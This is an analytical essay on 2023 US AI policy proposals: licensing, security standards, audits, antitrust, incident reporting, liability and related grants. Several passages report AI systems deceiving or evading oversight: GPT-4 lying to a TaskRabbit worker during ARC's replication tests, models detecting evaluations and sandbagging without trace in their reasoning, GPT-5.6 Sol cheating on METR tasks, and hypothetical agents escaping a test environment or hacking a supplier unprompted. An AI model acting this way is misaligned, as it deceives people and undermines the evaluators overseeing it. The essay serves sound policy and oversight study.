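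Another RAND study looked at security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Idea 5 covers only the requirements. It also protects only the model, though the research behind it might be nearly as valuable to a competitor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to such knowledge, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already follow the practices at the lower levels.

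### Idea 8: research on better defenses

In 2024, nobody could have complied with a law that required SL5. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. One missing technology was a sealed device, similar to the modules in which banks keep their encryption keys, that could run an AI model for customers while keeping its weights locked inside. Another was confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but it was not yet ready for commercial use.

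Idea 8 was for the government to fund defensive security research. Muehlhauser thought even the broadest funding would help, though the government could focus it on the systems that developers use to train and run frontier models.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, combined parts of ideas 5 and 8 (IFP 2025). It proposed requiring advanced AI data centers to meet existing federal security standards as a condition of federal assistance. Because those standards do not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, it also wanted the government to help directly with design, staff screening, test break-ins and new research on hardware security. The requirement is weaker than idea 5, because a company that took no federal assistance would have no new duty, but it offers developers something in return.

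### Idea 6: what an outside test looked like in 2023

Idea 6 would require developers to put frontier models through strict safety tests, some of them run by an independent auditor who met certain criteria. As an example, Muehlhauser cited two pages of the GPT-4 system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server and given a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more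 robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding traces of the program's activity.

GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, but one of ARC's tasks became famous. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When ARC prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), ARC's full report shows that the model had heavy human support. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie, but much weaker evidence that it could have carried out the scheme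 alone.

ARC's limited access to GPT-4 was a more serious flaw in the test as a model for a legal requirement. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on the tasks, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need both to judge the released model reliably, but released it anyway. A law based on this example would have to specify which version the auditor tests and how much access the developer must give.

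A developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product. In their *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security set out what an outside evaluator needs. They were answering the same White House request as the GovAI researchers. The evaluator should have clear objectives, professional training and standard methods. It should at least be able to see the model's outputs, and possibly to fine-tune the model and learn about its training data. Its pay should not depend on the result, and it should not sell the developer other services. Fist and colleagues also recommended keeping parts of some tests secret, because a result is worthless if the developer has trained its model to pass the test, even by accident.

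Muehlhauser did not say what should happen when a model fails. Idea 6 alone would produce information but give no one the power to act on it. Under idea 4, the government could act by refusing a license.

### What evaluators could and could not measure in 2026

Many models can now detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test might deliberately do badly to hide its capabilities, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this increasingly affects black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Apollo tests models for deception and wants access to their internal workings as well.

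IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' written reasoning readable, standardize access for outside evaluators and strengthen safeguards after release. Readable reasoning helps when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Meta's Muse Spark did so, and even named Apollo, according to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. But according to the same post, researchers who looked inside Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without any trace in its written reasoning. Apollo's request seems more important in such cases.

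Scoring has also become harder. ARC's testing team later became a separate organization, METR, which estimates a model's "time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reported, so it has few tasks long enough to test very capable models. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it would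 have depended on how the auditor treated cheating.

Evaluators have responded partly by examining the company as well as the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes how to analyze a developer's internal incidents and whether its own AI agents could get away with serious harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also covers the whole organization, proposes several levels of assurance, and devotes an appendix to the risks of letting the audited company pay its auditor. This approach is closer to a financial audit than to ARC's experiment and would require far more access than OpenAI gave ARC.

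### Idea 7: safety research that could backfire

Idea 7 was to fund particular kinds of research on alignment, interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and evaluation. Muehlhauser warned that if the government did not specify the kinds of research well enough, the funding could widen the gap between what models can do and people's ability to align, interpret and test them.

This can happen because much research that improves safety also makes models more useful. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to make up fewer facts, and the model scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on one of the company's internal tests. A funding agency could reasonably call that safety research, but it also gives customers a better product. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that the remaining errors can do more damage once users trust the model more because it is more truthful.

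If safety methods are two years behind capabilities, and a research program advances the methods by three months and capabilities by five, the gap grows by two months, even if all of the program's projects are good safety research. To avoid this, the agency has to ask for work that would be of little use to someone who only wanted a stronger model. Fist and colleagues preferred research that applied specifically to frontier systems and aimed at high confidence that they can be trusted, and gave a National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems as an example. The problem is smaller for idea 8, since securing a model's weights does not make the model more capable.

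### Idea 9: what rivals may agree on

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so a cautious company lawyer might discourage contact with a rival even about safety. Idea 9 would create a safe harbor for collaboration on AI safety and security. It would limit what antitrust enforcers and private plaintiffs could challenge, without imposing obligations on developers, in the hope that companies would share more.

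Suppose one developer discovers that a program used across the industry lets intruders copy model weights. It warns two rivals, and all three fix the problem. The three companies still compete on price, quality and release dates, so the warning raises little antitrust concern, and a 2015 federal law already protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. A new safe harbor would matter more for information that is not clearly about cybersecurity, such as a trick that defeats several models' safety training, or test results on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

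If the same three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months for more testing, their customers would have to wait, and none of the three could win business by releasing first. Antitrust law is strict about agreements among rivals that restrict supply, and a good motive may not make one legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that the ban protected public safety.

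Muehlhauser wanted to preserve "the basic goals of antitrust policy," so a narrow safe harbor would presumably cover the warning but not the delay. In an intermediate case, the developers might design a common safety test and each decide for itself what to do about the results, which looks like collaboration on safety. If they also promised one another not to release any model that failed, they would have agreed to a delay in advance, and a narrow safe harbor probably wouldn't protect that promise. A regulator with authority over releases could order the same delay without an agreement between the companies.

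### Idea 10: which incidents a regulator would hear about

Idea 10 would require reports of certain harms and near misses, so that regulators could identify dangers and adapt quickly. Muehlhauser suggested aviation, data breach notices and some vulnerability disclosure schemes as models, and thought a regulator could keep many reports confidential. He did not specify who would have to report, though the developer and the company using the model would often have different information about an incident.

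American aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also send confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Idea 10 would be compulsory, but like the NASA system, it depends on learning about accidents that almost happened.

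Data breach laws have a different purpose. They require a company to tell people when someone has obtained their personal information, so that those people can change a password or watch their bank account. The laws don't require notice of a breach that almost happened. The table compares the two approaches for some possible AI incidents and assumes that the confidential system covers security as well as safety.

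| Incident | Confidential report, as in aviation | Data breach notice |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies customers' conversations, including medical details | Yes | Yes |
| A hacker copies model weights but no customer data | Yes | Usually not |
| An AI agent escapes its test environment, and staff stop it before it does harm | Yes | No |
| A model gives a user dangerous laboratory advice, and the company closes the account | Yes | No |
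| An AI agent deletes a customer's records without anyone having copied them | Yes | Usually not |

Breach notices would not cover most of what worried Muehlhauser. Vulnerability disclosure would extend reporting to weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. A researcher who finds one usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing the finding.

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the regulator acts on the reports. It also affects lawsuits, because a report about a near miss could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger before a later accident. Unless the law limits that use, lawyers will advise their clients to report as little as they can. But too strict a limit would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence.

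### Idea 11: who pays

Idea 11 would clarify when AI developers are liable for concrete harms, especially physical and financial ones, including harms from negligent security. Muehlhauser wanted a new framework to deal with models that carry out actions. Clearer liability was meant to give developers a reason to invest more in safety.

Suppose a security measure costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance that a model's weights are stolen from 4 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, and criminals who used the stolen model would cost other people $200 million. The measure would save the developer an average of $3 million a year (3 percent of $100 million), which is less than it costs. Counting other people's losses as well, it would save $9 million a year (3 percent of $300 million), so a developer that had to pay for those losses too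 would buy it.

The victims might still lose in court. They would have to show that the criminals used this model, that the developer owed them a duty of care, and that the developer was still responsible even though someone else committed the crime. They would have a fair argument if an employee had stolen the weights from a company with no insider-threat program. If a foreign intelligence service had broken through SL4 defenses, the developer could reply that it had taken reasonable care. A clear statute could settle some of these questions in advance, and RAND's security levels could help a court decide what care was reasonable, although RAND did not write them as a legal standard.

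In the other case, a small manufacturer tells an AI agent to find cheaper parts. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to look at its prices and disables them for two days, which costs the supplier $500,000. The supplier can't sue the model, which isn't a legal person. The manufacturer asked only for cheaper parts, and the developer had never heard of the supplier. Under a negligence rule, the supplier would have to prove that the manufacturer or the developer had been careless, perhaps because the developer had seen similar behavior in tests and released the agent anyway. Under strict liability, the developer would pay even if it had been careful. Muehlhauser did not choose between these rules. Fist and colleagues also thought Congress should examine whether existing law was adequate, because models were becoming more opaque and autonomous and there was little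 agreement on what counts as reasonable care.

Tyler Cowen opposed idea 11 in his reply to the list because he did not think the supplier of a general-purpose technology should be liable for harm done with it. His objection is stronger when a model answers questions and a person decides what to do with the answers than when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company worth $50 billion little more reason to prevent $5 trillion of damage than to prevent $50 billion. For the catastrophes that most concerned Muehlhauser, liability could only supplement the other ideas.

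### Five options he left out

In a footnote, Muehlhauser named five other kinds of policy he had deliberately omitted. One was export controls on hardware, which the United States already had. He thought they would need constant upkeep by officials who understood the technology.

He also left out measures to boost American AI, such as the chip subsidies and research funding he had come to doubt. He thought high-skilled immigration might be an exception because it moves existing talent between countries, but he was unsure, since the same people might advance AI faster in the United States than elsewhere. Cowen complained that the list regulated companies but left government support for AI alone, and asked sarcastically whether to end high-skilled immigration too. The footnote partly addresses this complaint, although Muehlhauser did not propose ending any existing program.

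He ranked rules that would only slow AI down, such as the change to fair use, below ideas that would also reduce the risks directly. He believed the world needed global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He therefore preferred that the United States act first, as it had with the chip controls.

The last omission was a national research cloud, a publicly funded computing service for researchers. He guessed that it would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research in general and let more people train dangerously large models. He added that a cloud that gave each university team a small share of its chips would be much less worrying than one that let a single team use them all at once.

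## April to October 2023: the argument over licensing

The first public replies to the list included a practical comment from MathiasKB about shutdown procedures and a far more hostile response from Tyler Cowen on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Cowen wrote that he was "OK with some of these" if the government applied them liberally, but he did not say which. He rejected idea 2 (hardware features), idea 11 (liability) and probably the limits on API access in idea 1. He reserved judgment on ideas 3 to 6, which include licenses for clusters and models, because he did not know how strict the standard would be or who would decide. He gave no verdict on ideas 7 to 10 or 12.

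Cowen's example of tolerable regulation was the iPhone, whose new editions need regulatory consent. He thought this hadn't held back progress much. American regulators approve phones because phones transmit radio signals, which a laboratory can measure against published limits. Nobody had published such limits for the dangers of an AI model, so the comparison supports licensing only if someone can write those limits. Cowen also expected idea 2 to drive a lot of activity underground, and complained that the fears behind such ideas "have never even been modeled."

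### From a private email to a Senate framework

On April 19, 2023, two days after Muehlhauser published his list, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a separate, detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October. Alstott wanted Congress to require licenses that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, which was also the purpose of Muehlhauser's ideas 1 and 4. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, and told them it was not a RAND report. A RAND spokesperson later said the proposal had not been final.

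Alstott could hardly have written a detailed plan and shown it to 40 people in the two days after the list appeared, so both men probably drew on the same discussions among specialists. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, made the case before the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. RAND received a grant from Open Philanthropy that April and denied that the money influenced its recommendations.

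On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed licensing before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he proposed a US or global agency to license powerful AI systems. The agency could also "take that license away," according to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman also says that American power over the chip supply chain could make international standards workable. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

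In July, 24 researchers published a much fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Some worked at universities and think tanks, and others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, three of the companies that a licensing law would affect. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed of what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one of three options for securing compliance, alongside voluntary certification and an authority that could punish violations.

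They endorsed licensing conditionally, writing that it was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities," where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it could be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023. But they also advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to need regulation, so the conditions for licensing could soon be met.

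They mainly meant a license to release a model widely, similar to the approval of a new drug. They thought a license to develop one, which idea 4 requires, might be a useful addition, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. Not every author endorsed every claim in the paper. They thanked Muehlhauser and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark for feedback, though neither necessarily agreed with them.

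In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a one-page framework for an AI law. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

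The framework thus combined idea 4 with parts of ideas 6 and 10. It also included liability, as in idea 11, and export controls on models, though only for adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights, whereas idea 1 would cover every destination. The three written proposals from 2023 whose terms are public differ a good deal in whom they would affect:

| Proposal | What needs a license | Would it cover the models of 2023? |
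|---|---|---|
| Idea 4 (April) | Development | Probably not, with a threshold of $1 billion of compute |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (July) | Wide release, and possibly development | No |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September) | Development of general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | Yes, including GPT-4 |

The senators therefore went further than the researchers had recommended. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, 2023). A year later the framework was still a proposal, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

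To show why a reporting duty would not be enough, supporters of licensing had to defend four claims: a model might be severely dangerous in ways nobody noticed before release, penalties after the harm would come too late, regulators could tell which developers needed a license, and they could judge whether a model was safe enough.

### Can severe danger stay hidden until release?

Markus Anderljung, the paper's lead author, explained the first claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Developers can predict fairly well that a larger language model will guess the next piece of text better, but not which tasks it will learn. A model might be hopeless at multiplying three-digit numbers until, at some larger size, it suddenly becomes reasonably good. Researchers have seen similar jumps in unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though Anderljung and colleagues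 note that others dispute how sudden these jumps are. If the ability to design a biological weapon appeared in the same way, a developer might release a model without knowing it had that ability.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction." He wanted to know what the claims were based on and how likely the disasters were. He also thought Congress would spend so little time on AI that there might be only one chance to pass a law. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect the harm AI systems already do through bias, misinformation, and violations of copyright and privacy.

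Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities this dangerous, and that it was very difficult to predict when later ones might. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. But researchers had asked it to look for toxic molecules, so the experiment shows that an AI system can be dangerous, not that its developer can miss the danger. Venkatasubramanian's question about likelihood therefore had no good answer. A small chance of a very large disaster can still justify precautions, but it's hard to say how expensive they should be if nobody can estimate the chance.

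Raji's concern is about priorities, and it would matter even if the catastrophic risks were real. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is some evidence against it, since the senators included deepfakes, civil rights and children's safety in the same document as licenses for general-purpose models. But the framework was only an outline, and lawmakers would have had to choose among these issues when they turned it into a bill and looked for votes.

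### Do penalties come too late?

The leak of Meta's language model, LLaMA, within a week of its release to approved researchers illustrates the second claim. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, though later research found that such copies fall short of the original. Even a very large fine could not have recovered LLaMA's weights once they were online.

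At the May hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery proposed regulating AI "at the point of risk," where people use the technology. A hospital that used AI for diagnosis would answer to medical regulators, and a bank that used it to approve loans would answer to financial regulators, no matter who had made the model. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that rules for particular sectors were useful, but replied that the people most likely to cause a catastrophe, such as terrorists and hostile governments, don't obey such rules. This argument works for biological weapons but not for biased hiring, since regulators can already reach employers.

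The claim is also weaker for models that stay on their developer's servers. If OpenAI finds that GPT-4 gives dangerous advice, it can change the model or withdraw it the same day, and an agency could have the power to order either step without having licensed the model. The argument that remedies come too late therefore supports security requirements and a license to publish weights more clearly than a license for every frontier model.

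### Can regulators find the developers?

In 2023 this claim was easy to defend. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that only a handful of organizations were training them. He and his co-authors suggested starting with models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, which was possibly more than any model had used by then. On the assumptions used earlier, Muehlhauser's $1 billion would have bought about three times that much compute. A developer would have trouble hiding such a project, especially if the government also tracked chips under idea 3.

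"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition of frontier models was not precise enough for a law. Some of its authors preferred to define them as models that pushed the limits of AI capability, because a definition based on danger requires someone to assess the danger before knowing whether the rule applies. Other developers commonly reproduced a new result within one or two years, so a law covering any model as capable as GPT-4 would apply to a few companies at first and to more every year. The paper suggested that if millions of people could eventually train dangerous models, governments might instead have to regulate how people use them and prepare defenses.

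Developers might also move abroad, as Muehlhauser had worried in 2020. The paper suggested applying the rules to any model used in the United States, so that foreign companies would have to comply to serve American customers. That gives little leverage over a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free and doesn't need American customers. Regulators could probably have found nearly all the relevant developers in 2023, but they couldn't count on being able to do so later.

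### Can officials judge safety?

Durbin supported a new agency but told the witnesses he wasn't sure the government could respond "quickly and with enough expertise." Cowen had asked who would make the decisions. Commenting on the senators' framework, CSET wrote that someone would have to define the key elements of licensing for it to be done appropriately. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that there was no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

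This claim is in tension with the first one. If the company that built a model can miss a dangerous capability, an official with less access and less experience will probably miss it too. The paper described exhaustive testing as nearly impossible and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that some abilities emerge only after a million people have used a model. It also cited a user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that a strange string of characters made it malfunction. An agency that relied on a clean test result might therefore approve a dangerous model, but it could not approve any model if it required proof of safety.

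Gary Marcus, a professor who testified alongside Altman, proposed a cabinet-level organization with technical staff. He also wanted independent scientists to test models before wide release, as in a clinical trial. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that if tests found nothing severe but left notable doubts, the developer could release the model with careful monitoring and limits on who could get the weights, perhaps for 12 months. They also suggested a shorter assessment of released models every three months or so, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of them. Regulators similarly watch for side effects after they approve a drug. These assessments help most when the developer can still withdraw the model.

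The Blumenthal–Hawley framework avoids part of the problem because an official can check whether a company has a testing program without knowing how dangerous its next model will be. Such a license would be practical, but it would mainly certify the company's procedures.

Of the four claims, the claim that the agency would be independent was the hardest to defend in 2023. Independence depends partly on expertise. Anderljung and colleagues warned of regulatory capture, in which regulators who know much less than the companies can end up serving the companies' interests. The senators' conflict-of-interest rules would help against officials who hope for a job in the industry, but not against ignorance, and strict rules might make it harder to hire the people who understand the technology best.

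### "Picking winners"

A license might also protect the companies that already have one. In June 2023 Jack Clark wrote on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners," according to Politico. Raji thought that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would strengthen the existing monopolies. She named OpenAI and Anthropic as likely beneficiaries, both of which had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who could work on risky AI would favor the current leaders. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that regulation can increase the power of established companies, and suggested subsidies for smaller ones.

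Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico he expected the opposite. He said rules for frontier models would burden "companies that already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic," and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems that the rules need not cover.

The arithmetic depends on which companies the rules cover. Suppose a license costs every developer $4 million a year in tests, audits and legal work, and the law applies to any model trained with at least as much compute as $40 million buys today. Both figures are assumptions, though the $40 million fits the researchers' estimate that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars.

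| Developer | Yearly training budget | License cost, with the threshold | License cost, if the law covered everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $400 million | 1 percent of budget | 1 percent |
| Challenger training its first frontier model | $40 million | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Start-up with a small model | $4 million | Nothing | 100 percent |

Levine is right about the start-up, as long as the threshold exempts it. But the challenger pays a share of its budget ten times as large as the established company's, and the challenger is the one that might take customers from OpenAI. A slow decision would hurt the challenger even more. If it spent $1.5 million a month on staff and rented chips while waiting six months for a license, the delay would cost $9 million, more than twice the price of the license. Meanwhile, the established company could keep selling its existing models.

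The threshold in idea 4 was much higher. A $4 million license would add only 0.4 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, so the fixed cost alone would hardly deter anyone who could afford to train the model. This is the best version of Levine's argument. It works less well for the senators' framework, which had no compute threshold and would have covered a small company that made facial recognition software. A threshold fixed in FLOP would also protect start-ups less as computing got cheaper. If prices halved every two years, as assumed earlier, the $40 million model in the example would cost $2.5 million to train after eight years. The start-up could then afford to train it, but the license would cost more than the training.

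A large company can also pay more than its rivals and still benefit overall. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $1.3 billion in October 2023, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). If licensing kept out a competitor that would have taken 1 percent of its sales, OpenAI would keep $13 million a year in revenue, over three times the assumed cost of the license. Levine's reply addresses what the rules would cost large companies but not what those companies might gain from weaker competition.

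None of this shows that the companies or their funder supported licensing for the money. Politico found that several prominent supporters of licensing had received Open Philanthropy's support, directly or through their think tanks. It also reported that a fellow in Blumenthal's office, whose salary the foundation funded, had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, and said the senator made his own decisions. Clark's opposition is evidence that the foundation and the companies close to it did not share a position, since he rejected one of Muehlhauser's main ideas while Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board.

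Altman also changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring advance government approval of models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). By then he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The senators' priorities had shifted from safety to competition with China, so his change could reflect politics, OpenAI's interests or a sincere change of mind. But if licensing would have protected OpenAI as much as critics of licensing expected, Altman gave up that protection by opposing it.

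## 2023 to 2025: what the grants show

The dispute over licensing was partly about Open Philanthropy's money, because several people who wanted licenses worked at organizations it funded. The list was Muehlhauser's personal opinion, but he also led the team that chose the AI governance grants, so the twelve ideas may have affected its choices.

No known public document shows that the staff used the list to select grants. The best evidence would be a statement from them that they picked a grant because it advanced one of the ideas. Without one, the only evidence is the grants themselves. A grant for research on hardware security features fits idea 2, but a grant for "AI governance" could fit almost any idea on the list. Money for a named project shows what a funder wanted more clearly than general support, which the grantee may spend on any of its work. Timing also matters, but a grant from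 May 2023 proves little because the staff had probably been considering it before the list came out.

At the end of the post, Muehlhauser invited readers with skills, networks or funding to fill in a form if they wanted to develop or advocate for any of the ideas. He and some of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy could see the answers, which he promised not to share further without permission. Open Philanthropy could easily have gone on to fund some of the people who replied. The form might also have brought in money from other donors, which wouldn't appear among Open Philanthropy's grants. But there is no known public record of who replied, or of any grant that came from a reply.

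### Fourteen grants and their stated purposes

The table uses the short descriptions that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published with their grants. Two of the descriptions come from a wiki that copies the data. None of them cites the list of policy ideas, so matching them to ideas takes some judgment.

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Closest idea | General support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
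| Technology policy fellowship (later Horizon) | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | Training and placements in AI or biosecurity policy | None | No |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance | None in particular | No, but very broad |
| Rethink Priorities | After March 2022 | $154,801 | AI governance research, mainly on hardware security features | 2 | No |
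| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Fellowships and research on emerging technology | None in particular | In effect |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | None in particular | Yes |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | None in particular | Yes |
| Foundation for American Innovation | June 2023 | $552,500 | Policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety | None in particular | No |
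| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Several initiatives on emerging technology | None in particular | In effect |
| OpenMined | After September 2023 | $10,943,400 | Secure enclaves for testing frontier models | 6 | No |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Salaries and operating costs | None in particular | Yes |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | Final grant for the same work | None in particular | Partly |
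| GovAI | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | None in particular | Yes |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2024 | $713,000 | Risk management frameworks and AI standards | 6 | No |
| Lee Foster | 2022–2024 | $223,000 | Database of language model misuse | 10 | No |

These grants add up to about $49.6 million. About $28.5 million of that was general support or money that RAND's chief executive could spend as he chose. The four grants that fit an idea total $12 million, of which OpenMined received $10.9 million. Without OpenMined, the other three make up just under 3 percent of the remaining money. The table isn't a complete record of the program, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

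### The projects closest to an idea

The hardware grant to Rethink Priorities is the closest match, corresponding to idea 2. Open Philanthropy wrote that the grant followed support from March 2022, so the foundation was already funding the group's work a year before the list appeared. It also gave Rethink Priorities $2.7 million over two years to expand its research on AI governance, and its description of that grant does not mention hardware. The hardware grant was therefore a small addition to an existing relationship.

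OpenMined's project deals with a practical obstacle to idea 6. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. An outside evaluator could use one to run secret test questions on a developer's model without showing the developer the questions or getting a copy of the weights. The grant funded two years of work with enclaves and a program called PySyft, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. The project would make independent tests easier to arrange, but it doesn't oblige any developer to accept them.

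A legal requirement for independent tests would also need criteria for the auditor to apply. The Berkeley grant paid for work on such criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)* records that the grant followed support from April 2022, so the foundation already had a grantee on this subject too.

Lee Foster's database is further from the idea it resembles, idea 10. According to Open Philanthropy, the database was to record attempts to misuse language models, with a quarterly summary. Idea 10 would make reports compulsory and include close calls that nobody outside the company knows about. A private researcher can't compel anyone to report, though a good collection of misuse cases might help a regulator decide what to ask for.

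None of the 14 grants was for a project on antitrust (idea 9), liability (idea 11) or emergency shutdown (idea 12). In April 2023, a reader of the list had suggested that a wealthy donor might subsidize companies' costs of adopting a shutdown procedure, an approach that would not have needed a law.

A March 2025 grant comes closer to funding a campaign for a particular policy. The Institute for Security and Technology received $240,597 for research and workshops to "develop and build support for" better enforcement of chip export controls, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative*. But Muehlhauser had deliberately left hardware export controls off his list of twelve ideas, so this grant fits his footnote on omitted policies better than any idea on the list.

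### What general support can hide

RAND had the most freedom in how to use its grants. Jason Matheny used the April 2023 gift to start a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Muehlhauser recommended that gift the same month he published the list. He also recommended the October gift. Matheny put part of it into RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Neither the school nor the center has much to do with the twelve ideas.

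Three later gifts brought the total to $29.5 million, not counting $10 million for biosecurity that Politico reported separately. According to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's colleague Trevor Levin recommended the $6 million gift for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The gift descriptions don't mention RAND's study of how to protect model weights (idea 5).

GovAI's use of its money is easier to see. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* describes the $3 million only as support for an organization that does research and trains people. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, several of its researchers worked on *Frontier AI Regulation* that year, and it also produced papers on know-your-customer rules for computing providers and on the risks of publishing model weights. This work bears on ideas 4, 3 and 1, respectively. But GovAI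 also hired its first staff researcher on job automation and raised its intake of three-month fellows from 12 to 24.

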